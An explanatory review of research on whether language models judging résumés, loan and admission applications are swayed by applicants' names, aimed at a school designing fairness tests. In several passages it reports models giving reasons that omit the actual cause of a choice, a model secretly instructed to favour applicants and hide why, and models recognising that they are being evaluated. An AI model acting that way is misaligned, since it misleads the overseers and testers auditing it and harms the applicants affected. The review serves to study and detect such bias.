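*Can AI Judge You?* built its résumés in a similar way but had four models score each one from 0 to 100, so it measured the effects of names and qualifications in the same units. For each of 14 jobs in India, it compared a résumé that met the requirements with versions that lacked one to three required qualifications or had one to three extra ones.

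The effect of a qualification on the score varied greatly between models and jobs. For a backend software engineer, removing the evidence of database skills lowered the score by about 4 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, 8 with MiniMax-M3 and 20 with GPT-OSS-120B. Removing the evidence of software testing raised DeepSeek's score by 2 points, when it should have lowered it. Adding a preferred skill raised the score by 1 to 4 points.

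The audit then compared names from ten combinations of gender and ethnic group on the full résumé, and again on the version without three required qualifications. Each comparison used only one version, so differences in qualifications couldn't affect the results. All 29 statistically significant differences came from Nemotron, one of the four models tested.

Nemotron's median scores for the surgeon's résumé, described earlier, differed by 7 points between Hispanic male names and South Asian female names. In the software job, no single missing requirement lowered this model's score by more than 4 points. For a hospital operations manager, one missing requirement lowered the score by anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points. A 7-point difference between names could therefore cancel out a real difference in qualifications. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different jobs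 and the name difference is one example from many comparisons.

A parallel test with Indian surnames found no overall difference between surnames linked to historically disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames, but individual scores sometimes differed greatly. When the résumé lacked two requirements for the surgeon's job, DeepSeek gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70, although both had scored 72 with the full résumé. For another job, Nemotron scored the candidate with the disadvantaged group's surname higher, at 78 versus 55.

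Such pairs were picked out afterwards from thousands of scores, and a model's score for one résumé can vary from call to call, so they don't establish that names matter more once a résumé has gaps. If names do matter more then, tests that compare equally strong candidates would be misleading. Scoring the same two names many more times would show whether the difference was real.

The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. DeepSeek and Nemotron picked the better résumé less than half the time when it came first in a pair, and far more often when it came second. A candidate's position could therefore cancel out an advantage in qualifications, even for models that showed little or no reaction to names. The weaker candidate didn't necessarily win most of the pairs in which the better résumé came first, because the models could also declare a tie.

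Names also had much less effect than qualifications in the experiments by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache. The largest difference between names was about a twentieth of the effect of publishing in *Nature*, and the upper end of its confidence interval was about a tenth. A difference that small could change the choice between two candidates with almost identical records, but not between a strong candidate and a weak one.

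### When high grades help some candidates less

A name can also change how much credit a model gives for a good grade. Suppose a model gives women only 80% as much credit as men for each grade point above 6. A woman with 8.4 then gets 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 points of credit and a man with 8 gets 2, so the model picks the man despite his lower grade. A woman with 6.9 gets 0.72 and a man with 6.5 gets 0.5, so the model picks the woman. The woman's grade is 0.4 higher in both pairs, but gender outweighs that difference only in the pair with higher grades.

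*Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a study that asked several models to select and rank candidates for jobs, using 385,395 Chinese job advertisements. The study varied gender, GPA and university prestige independently, so a high GPA was equally common among men and women. A high GPA helped women significantly less than men (interaction coefficient −0.113). An elite university also helped women less (−0.066). The difference in how much a high GPA helped grew when the request simulated time pressure.

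The abstract also reports that women had 35% lower odds of selection. If the coefficient of −0.113 is in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of data, it would lower the odds by only about 11%. Most of the 35% would then have to come from something else, such as a general penalty against women. The abstract doesn't report the effect of a high GPA, so we can't tell whether women got 90% of the usual credit for one or only 20%.

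The design could have detected all three patterns, because it included men and women with both equal and unequal records. Its results suggest at least that gender affected close choices between strong candidates. The published figures don't show how often a woman with a high GPA lost to a man with a lower one.

Wang, Shen and Thaler found the opposite interaction, in which general skills helped women more than men. The two studies used different qualifications and labour markets, and a model might also react differently to a high GPA than to a list of skills.

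### Different documents with exchanged names

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, tested 20 models on a wider range of decisions, including university admissions, promotions and mortgages. For each of 24 situations, language models wrote 50 documents, such as application letters. The tested models chose between two different documents at a time, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and genders and asked again.

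When selection was good for the person, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. This fell to 54.1% when the line stating gender was removed and only the names signalled it. When selection was bad for the person, as in layoffs and evictions, the models chose the woman 48.7% of the time, so they didn't pick women more often in every kind of decision. When only names signalled ethnicity, the models selected people from each group at roughly equal rates.

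Swapping the names shows how many choices gender affected. If a model picks the same document both times, the man wins once and the woman once. For women to win 56.4% of the time, the pairs in which the woman won both times must outnumber those in which the man did by 12.8% of all pairs. The woman therefore won with both documents in at least about 13% of pairs. With names alone, the minimum is about 8%.

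Rozado didn't measure which document was better or by how much, so the models could have been using names to break ties or to override quality. Names were breaking ties if women won mainly when the two documents were close in quality, and overriding quality if women also won with clearly worse documents. Many pairs may have been close, because similar language models wrote all the documents for the same kinds of situation.

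As in Rozado's hiring experiment, the documents stayed in the same positions when the names changed. The models picked the first candidate 57.2% of the time, so order had about as much influence as gender.

The existing documents would allow a better test. A researcher could compare each document with many others, balancing names and positions, and estimate its quality from how often it won. They could then check whether women's advantage shrank as the quality gap grew.

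### Do names override grades?

The table shows which patterns each study could have detected. In the admissions and counselling studies, the cue was a label or a fact about the applicant, not a name.

| Study | Could it detect tie-breaking? | Could it detect overriding? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Only as a change in one applicant's chances | No, because the effect of scores is missing | Race mattered, in a direction that depended on training and instructions |
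| Nghiem and colleagues | Only indirectly, because it had no equal pairs | Yes | Family background often outweighed a fifth or more of performance |
| Adamczyk and colleagues | Yes, as a difference in scores | No, because the effect of grades is missing | Labels mattered less with concrete figures |
| Castleman and colleagues | Yes | Partly, because draws count as errors | Most models rarely picked the weaker résumé |
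| *Can AI Judge You?* | Yes, as a difference in scores | Yes, by comparing score points | Names mattered clearly for one model out of four |
| *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice* | Yes | Yes, but the abstract doesn't separate it | Women gained less from a high GPA |
| Rozado | Yes, but not separately from overriding | Not without a measure of quality | Women had a small advantage in favourable decisions |

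None of these studies shows that models choose by grades alone. The closest evidence is in *Can AI Judge You?*, where three models showed no significant differences between names, but those tests could have missed a small preference.

In studies that measured both effects, a large difference in qualifications usually mattered more than a name. The strongest evidence that other information can override qualifications comes from facts such as a fee waiver, which a model may treat as a legitimate reason to admit someone. Explicit labels can also matter in hiring. Wang and colleagues found an advantage for women equal to about a year of education, which would outweigh any smaller difference in schooling. The evidence that names alone can override qualifications comes mainly from Nemotron's scores and from the ambiguous errors in Castleman and colleagues' unequal pairs.

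The studies differ more on who benefits. The models Rozado tested and several of those Castleman and colleagues tested favoured women, while the models in the Chinese study penalised them, especially those with high grades. Low-income students did worse in the counselling study, but applicants with fee waivers did better in the admissions study. This may be because the counselling task partly involved prediction, and poorer students do on average face more obstacles to getting a degree. An admissions officer deciding whether to offer a place can instead treat those obstacles as a reason to help. A model asked to pick the best students could reason either way unless told that only grades count.

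All of these experiments leave out the small differences in grades that matter most near a cutoff. One missing qualification or one fifth of performance is a large difference compared with that between averages of 85.2 and 85.0. A tester could use pairs of transcripts whose averages differ by 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point on a 10-point scale, and swap the names and positions within each pair. If the student with the less favoured name wins half the time when 0.25 points ahead, the name is worth about a quarter of a point. If that student wins almost every time when only 0.1 points ahead, the name matters little unless the averages are almost equal.

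## Why a fair result on synthetic records may not hold in real use

A model could pass every test described so far and still be influenced by names once a school uses it. The tests record which students a model picks from artificial transcripts, usually after a short request. They don't show what happens inside the model, and a real request may bring out a preference that the artificial one didn't.

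### Fair decisions, biased internals

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked inside a model that treated names almost equally. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each pair with the same income, credit score, loan and county, but with a Black-associated name on one application and a white-associated name on the other. Gemma 3 12B, a freely downloadable Google model, approved 27.27% of the white-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name, a split that could easily be chance.

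The language model processes text in 48 successive layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Tripathy and Buckmann took the activations at the point where the model is about to answer, subtracted those for the white-named application in each pair from those for the Black-named one, and averaged the differences. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

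One paper concludes that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it just before answering. But the difference linked to race was about 1% of the size of the activations both halfway through the model and near the end, so much of its growth in the later layers reflects larger activations overall.

To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, they added it to the activations while the model was running, a technique called steering:

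new activation = old activation + α × average difference

Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed their activations towards the average for Black names. Doing this in layers 18 to 24, with the strength of the push (α) set to 40, turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Pushing Black-named applications towards the white average changed far fewer decisions. Qwen2.5 14B also made fair decisions without steering, but in that model the Black-named applications were more sensitive to the push.

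Steering shows that later layers can turn this difference into a denial, but not that they do so when the model reads an ordinary application. Changing a name adds about one average difference, whereas this experiment added 40, a push about two-fifths the size of the activations. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with the difference between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. That suggests the original effect didn't come only from disturbing the model. However, the same-group differences were also smaller, so the same α gave a weaker push.

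In another experiment, more relevant to a school, they had a second model search for instructions that would lower the approval rate for Black-named applicants without mentioning race. The most effective instruction from each of four searches produced gaps of about 28, 22, 8 and 2 percentage points. The two largest gaps came from instructions that told the model to consider the applicant's name, for example as a sign of "social credibility". A school is unlikely to write that, but the other two instructions called for applicants who fit an established mould, and a school could easily write something similar about its traditions.

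*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) gives better evidence that models use such information in ordinary decisions, although the models tested were openly biased. Nguyen and Tan generated university applicants with random grade averages and random numbers of activities and strong recommendation letters. Gemma 2B, a very small model, admitted applicants with white names about 15 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Telling it not to discriminate made the differences between groups larger. Another instruction made it reject everyone, which gave it a perfect fairness score.

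Nguyen and Tan then searched for the part of the activations that carries information about race. Suppose the model reads an application from Lakesha and another from Connor. The researchers replace one part of the activations for Lakesha's application with the same part from Connor's and leave the rest alone. If they have found the right part, the model should make the same decision as it would if Lakesha's application had Connor's name on it. They adjusted which part they swapped to make these decisions match as often as possible. The final swap gave the same decision as changing the name 74% to 85% of the time.

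Swapping values is closer to normal operation than steering with a large multiplier, because the model produces the swapped values itself when it reads a real name. But the part the researchers found covers 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it may carry information other than race. Replacing every applicant's values in that part with the average reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, though the method could fail when the researchers changed the prompt's layout or stated the applicant's race. A check of a model's internals with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

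A model has to represent a student's name somehow to put it on a shortlist, so an internal difference between names isn't unfair in itself. It becomes a problem if a request a school might plausibly make lets that difference affect the choice.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

Schools may not be able to spot such a problem by reading the model's reasons. In the mathematics award test, GPT-3.5 mostly withdrew its choices when asked to explain them. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating fairness, describes a simpler case in which a model had to guess which of two people was a top manager and which an assistant, knowing only that one liked birdwatching and the other disliked travelling. When the researchers exchanged the names, the model changed its verdict and used the same hobby to justify the new one. The names weren't necessarily the cause, since the verdict could also change when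 the researchers repeated an identical prompt, but either way the model found a reason for its choice.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automatic way to find influences that a model doesn't mention. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests characteristics that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style.
2. For each characteristic, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasizes the characteristic and one that removes or reverses it.
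3. The model under test reasons about each version and decides whether to accept the applicant.
4. McNemar's test, with a correction for the number of characteristics, checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
5. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of these answers cite the characteristic, the method drops it.

One task was university admissions, with 1,500 synthetic applicants who had academic records and personal statements. The method found unmentioned biases in six of the seven models. Four of them admitted applicants less often when their names sounded white, by 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Three admitted women more often, by about 3 to 6 points.

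The seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, differed mainly in how often its answers mentioned demographics. One characteristic related to race came up in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Its admissions answers sometimes included the explicit argument that a student "adds diversity value". The method doesn't count a bias that is acknowledged in the model's explanations, so a clean result doesn't mean that names had no effect. The 30% limit also means that some biases counted as "unmentioned" appear in a minority of the explanations.

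The researchers checked the method by giving a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The method detected 85% of these planted biases, but it can find only characteristics that its first model suggests. Rewriting an application may also change more than intended, and a separate quality check removed 42% of the suggested characteristics for that reason.

A selection test with synthetic transcripts avoids most of these difficulties because the tester knows which cue to change and can change only the name. The tester can also collect the model's reasons, but should judge the influence of names from its choices.

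### Equal averages and unstable individuals

A name can also change what happens to individual students without helping either group on average. Suppose two students are close to the cutoff. One gets a place in 90% of runs as Lucía and 60% as Fátima, while the other gets a place in 60% of runs as Lucía and 90% as Fátima. Each name has an average success rate of 75%, so a comparison of groups would show no difference, even though changing the name changes each student's chance of a place by 30 percentage points.

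Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a pattern that may be of this kind in a two-step hiring process. They generated 1,073 synthetic résumés and paired each with eight names, covering four racial or ethnic groups and both genders. Four models wrote nearly a million short summaries of how well the candidates suited real job advertisements. The first three sentences of each summary stated facts, and the fourth evaluated the candidate. Two judge models then scored the candidates' fit for the job from 1 to 10.

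Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the original résumés. These differences disappeared or became negligible when the judges read only the evaluative sentence, but the scores for a single résumé varied more between names. The table shows this for 5,000 sets of eight summaries written by Gemma. The last column gives the chance that the same résumé would score on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6 under two different names.

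| Judge | What it read | Scores differed by 2 or more points across the eight names | Two names gave different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The differences came from small changes in wording. Under one name, a candidate for chief executive had "the ability to direct staff", while under another the summary only listed staff management as part of the candidate's experience.

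Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. Some of it would have happened without changing the name, because eight summaries of the same résumé will differ a little. They ran each name only twice, so they had no set of eight summaries under one name for comparison. They found that 72% to 88% of the cases with unusually large changes between names also had unusually large changes when the name stayed the same. Changing the name therefore seems mostly to add to the instability of cases that were already unstable. But pairs of names from different racial groups generally produced large changes more often than pairs from the same group, so the variation wasn't all random.

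Whether this counts as discrimination is debatable. No group loses overall, and a decision that changes with the name may be no worse for a student than one that changes when the model is run again. Nghiem and colleagues reply that identical qualifications should get the same result whatever the name, and that arbitrary exclusion is harmful even if it falls on everyone equally. That seems right for a student who loses a place, and it is also a reason to reduce random variation from any source.

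*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in search models, which rank profiles by how closely they match a job. The researchers changed words that show grammatical gender, such as job titles, in synthetic freelancer profiles. In French, one model moved the changed profiles by an average of 162 places among about 4,000, but it favoured men and women almost equally, and most of the movement was too far down the list to matter to a recruiter. In English, the average shift was less than half a place for every model. A Spanish transcript that refers to "el alumno" or "la alumna" contains a gender cue that most English transcripts lack, so a fair result in one language may not hold in the other.

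A tester can find individual effects by running each version of a transcript many times. With 50 runs under each name, the margin of error for the 30-point difference in the example above would be about 16 points. Such effects aren't inevitable, since changing the name in the mortgage study altered only 1.5% of decisions in either direction.

A school could also run its real shortlist several times without changing any names and have a person review the students who are selected in some runs but not others. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that a single repeat would identify roughly three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to a name change.

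### What realistic requests change

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with the kind of short request that most tests use. Models read a résumé under different names, were told not to discriminate, and answered yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. In four freely downloadable models, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points.

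The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An older Claude model replaced Sonnet 4 in the top 10% test because Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone. Across all experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates and women.

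Karvonen and Marks tested whether passages praising diversity in Meta's text explained the gaps. When they removed those passages, the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps with text from General Motors and Palantir.

The extra details may have revealed an existing preference by making the model more selective. As in the earlier regression example, names have the most effect on candidates near the cutoff, and changing the request can move the cutoff. The gaps in interview rates can't show whether the preference already existed or the new text created it, but measuring the name effect in grade points could.

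A model's stated reasons do not always reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. According to *Small Changes, Big Impact*, which tested 18 models with and without explanations, asking for reasons may even make the problem worse.

### Removing the influence of race and gender

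Since instructions didn't prevent the bias, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations. They used a separate set of synthetic texts to find the average difference between Black and white people's profiles, and between men's and women's. Each difference gives a direction in the activations. While the model reads a résumé, they move its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

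new activation = v − (p − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the unit-length direction, p is v's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If Black-associated texts average 6 along the direction and white-associated ones average 2, b is 4. An activation at 6.5 moves down by 2.5 and one at 1 moves up by 3, so both end up at 4. The activation's components at right angles to the direction stay the same.

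The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The method also worked when the résumés had no names and indicated race through an alumni group at a historically Black college. Removing the direction removed most of the gap, so something along that direction must have contributed to it. This is stronger evidence about ordinary decisions than the effect of adding a large push would be, because the researchers only removed an existing difference.

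The remedy lowered two models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than half a percentage point, and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7 points. It requires access to the activations, which a school doesn't have if it uses a model through an online service. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for Black and white candidates and for men and women. To use it for Spanish and Arabic names, someone would have to find a new direction, then check that the model still ranked students properly by their grades.

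### Can models tell that it is a test?

A request with two identical transcripts and two carefully chosen names looks like a fairness test. If a model recognises it as one, it may be more careful than it would be with real applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models released in 2026 what their earlier requests had been for. When the candidates differed only by name, the models identified a test of fairness or bias in 89% of answers in their own words, and in every answer chosen from a list. When the applications also differed in quality, the models mentioned such a test in only 2% of answers in their own words, but chose it from the list 70% of the time. They chose it about as often (74%) when all the candidates in a group came from the same demographic group, so the list probably suggested the answer.

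The models' recognition that they were being tested doesn't seem to have hidden a large bias in that study, since the rankings they rarely recognised as tests showed no significant bias either. The models described the request only after ranking the candidates, so their answers don't show that they were thinking about a test while ranking.

Other research suggests that models can detect tests more generally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations of all six models it examined differed between test requests and ordinary ones. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

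It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a note to each request saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias for almost all models in a task about charitable donations. This shows that the models could behave differently, but the large bias without the note suggests that they hadn't been treating the original request as a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might instead behave worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

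Wording that resembles a bias test can also change a model's answer even if the model never detects that it is being tested. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) had six models choose pronouns for people with features such as long hair or a moustache. The models used "they" more and "he" less when prompts mentioned gender or gave explicit instructions. But some of these prompts asked a different question, requesting "the gendered pronoun" that came to mind instead of "the word".

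*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found that superficial choices in writing the prompts caused most of the variation in two standard fairness scores and could reverse which models looked fairer. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect when they reworded their hiring requests, so the problem doesn't affect every test equally.

A model is less likely to recognize a pool test as a test, because forty students with different grades and names look much more like a real application round than one transcript under two names. The tester can check whether the model recognized the test by asking it, in a separate conversation and without suggesting answers, what it thinks the request was for.

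### What artificial records leave out

Synthetic documents are more uniform than real ones, even when their designers try hard to vary them. Jouanneau and colleagues based their profiles on statistics from 660,000 real freelancers and added spelling mistakes and differences in tone. The synthetic profiles still had a vocabulary of 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 in an equally large sample of real profiles. They were also longer but had fewer paragraphs.

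Training a search model on the synthetic data still gave 80% of the improvement that came from training on the same amount of real data. But the variety missing from the synthetic data could matter for fairness if it is related to gender or origin. Nghiem and colleagues say their own résumés lack the differences in style that real applicants would show, and suggest that their results probably understate the bias in real use.

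A transcript is mostly numbers, so a synthetic one loses less of the writing style found in real records. Admissions files often also include teachers' comments and personal statements. MERIT uses PISA results to set its grades, but those results don't supply this kind of writing.

Models can easily detect background in such text, but it doesn't necessarily affect their decisions. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made 620 nameless résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests. Nine freely downloadable models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were faint. Yet the average difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo-Australian candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, however, used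 similar clues in Singapore and found that résumés suggesting Chinese or white men had an advantage.

Chen and Xiao also show that an artificial test can make a model look worse than it is. When the models had to choose one résumé from each pair, the ratio between selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time.

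Jouanneau and colleagues warn that future models may be trained on their published benchmark and score better as a result. The same could happen with the MERIT transcripts, which anyone can download. A tester can generate students with new names and grades so that no model has seen the exact records, but a model trained on descriptions of the test may still have learned what a fair answer looks like.

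A result also applies only to the model tested. Gao and colleagues found differences between successive models from the same company, so a school should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.

### Adding realism in steps

Despite these objections, it makes sense to start with synthetic records rather than ordinary student files, because the designer can control what each record contains and so isolate the effect of a name. The designer can then add realistic features gradually while keeping that control.

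Lukk tested language models with requests for financial help, using templates he wrote by hand after studying the length and content of about 1.3 million real appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe. In the more realistic version of his test, each person in a prompt asked for help with a different problem, so no single prompt looked like a comparison of names. He balanced names and problems across prompts so that he could still separate their effects.

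A school could build up its test in a similar way, with name swaps at every stage.

| What the tester uses | What a new name effect could come from |
|---|---|
| Plain transcripts and a short request | The names themselves |
| The same transcripts with the school's real instructions | The wording or the description of the school |
| The same transcripts with comments and personal statements | The way the model combines names with prose |
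| Real files, used with permission | Something the synthetic files lacked |

Adding features one at a time may not be enough. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, reasoning removed the gap that the company description had created, but asking for only the top 10% brought it back. A tester who never combined all three features would have missed the gap's return. Each feature can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations to test, which is manageable for a model that answers in seconds.

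Each stage also needs a check that the test can still detect a planted bias, like the differences Vohra and Ravikiran planted in their rankings. For example, the tester could give students with Spanish names a bonus of a quarter of a grade point in a copy of the model's rankings, then see whether the analysis recovers it. If it doesn't, a fair result at that stage is little evidence that the model is unbiased.

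Name swaps are harder with real files. An essay about growing up in Tetouan would look odd under the name Lucía García, and a model might react to the mismatch instead of the name. The tester could rewrite such passages, but that would make the files less real. The tester could also leave these students out, but the test would then miss the students whose files reveal the most about their origin.
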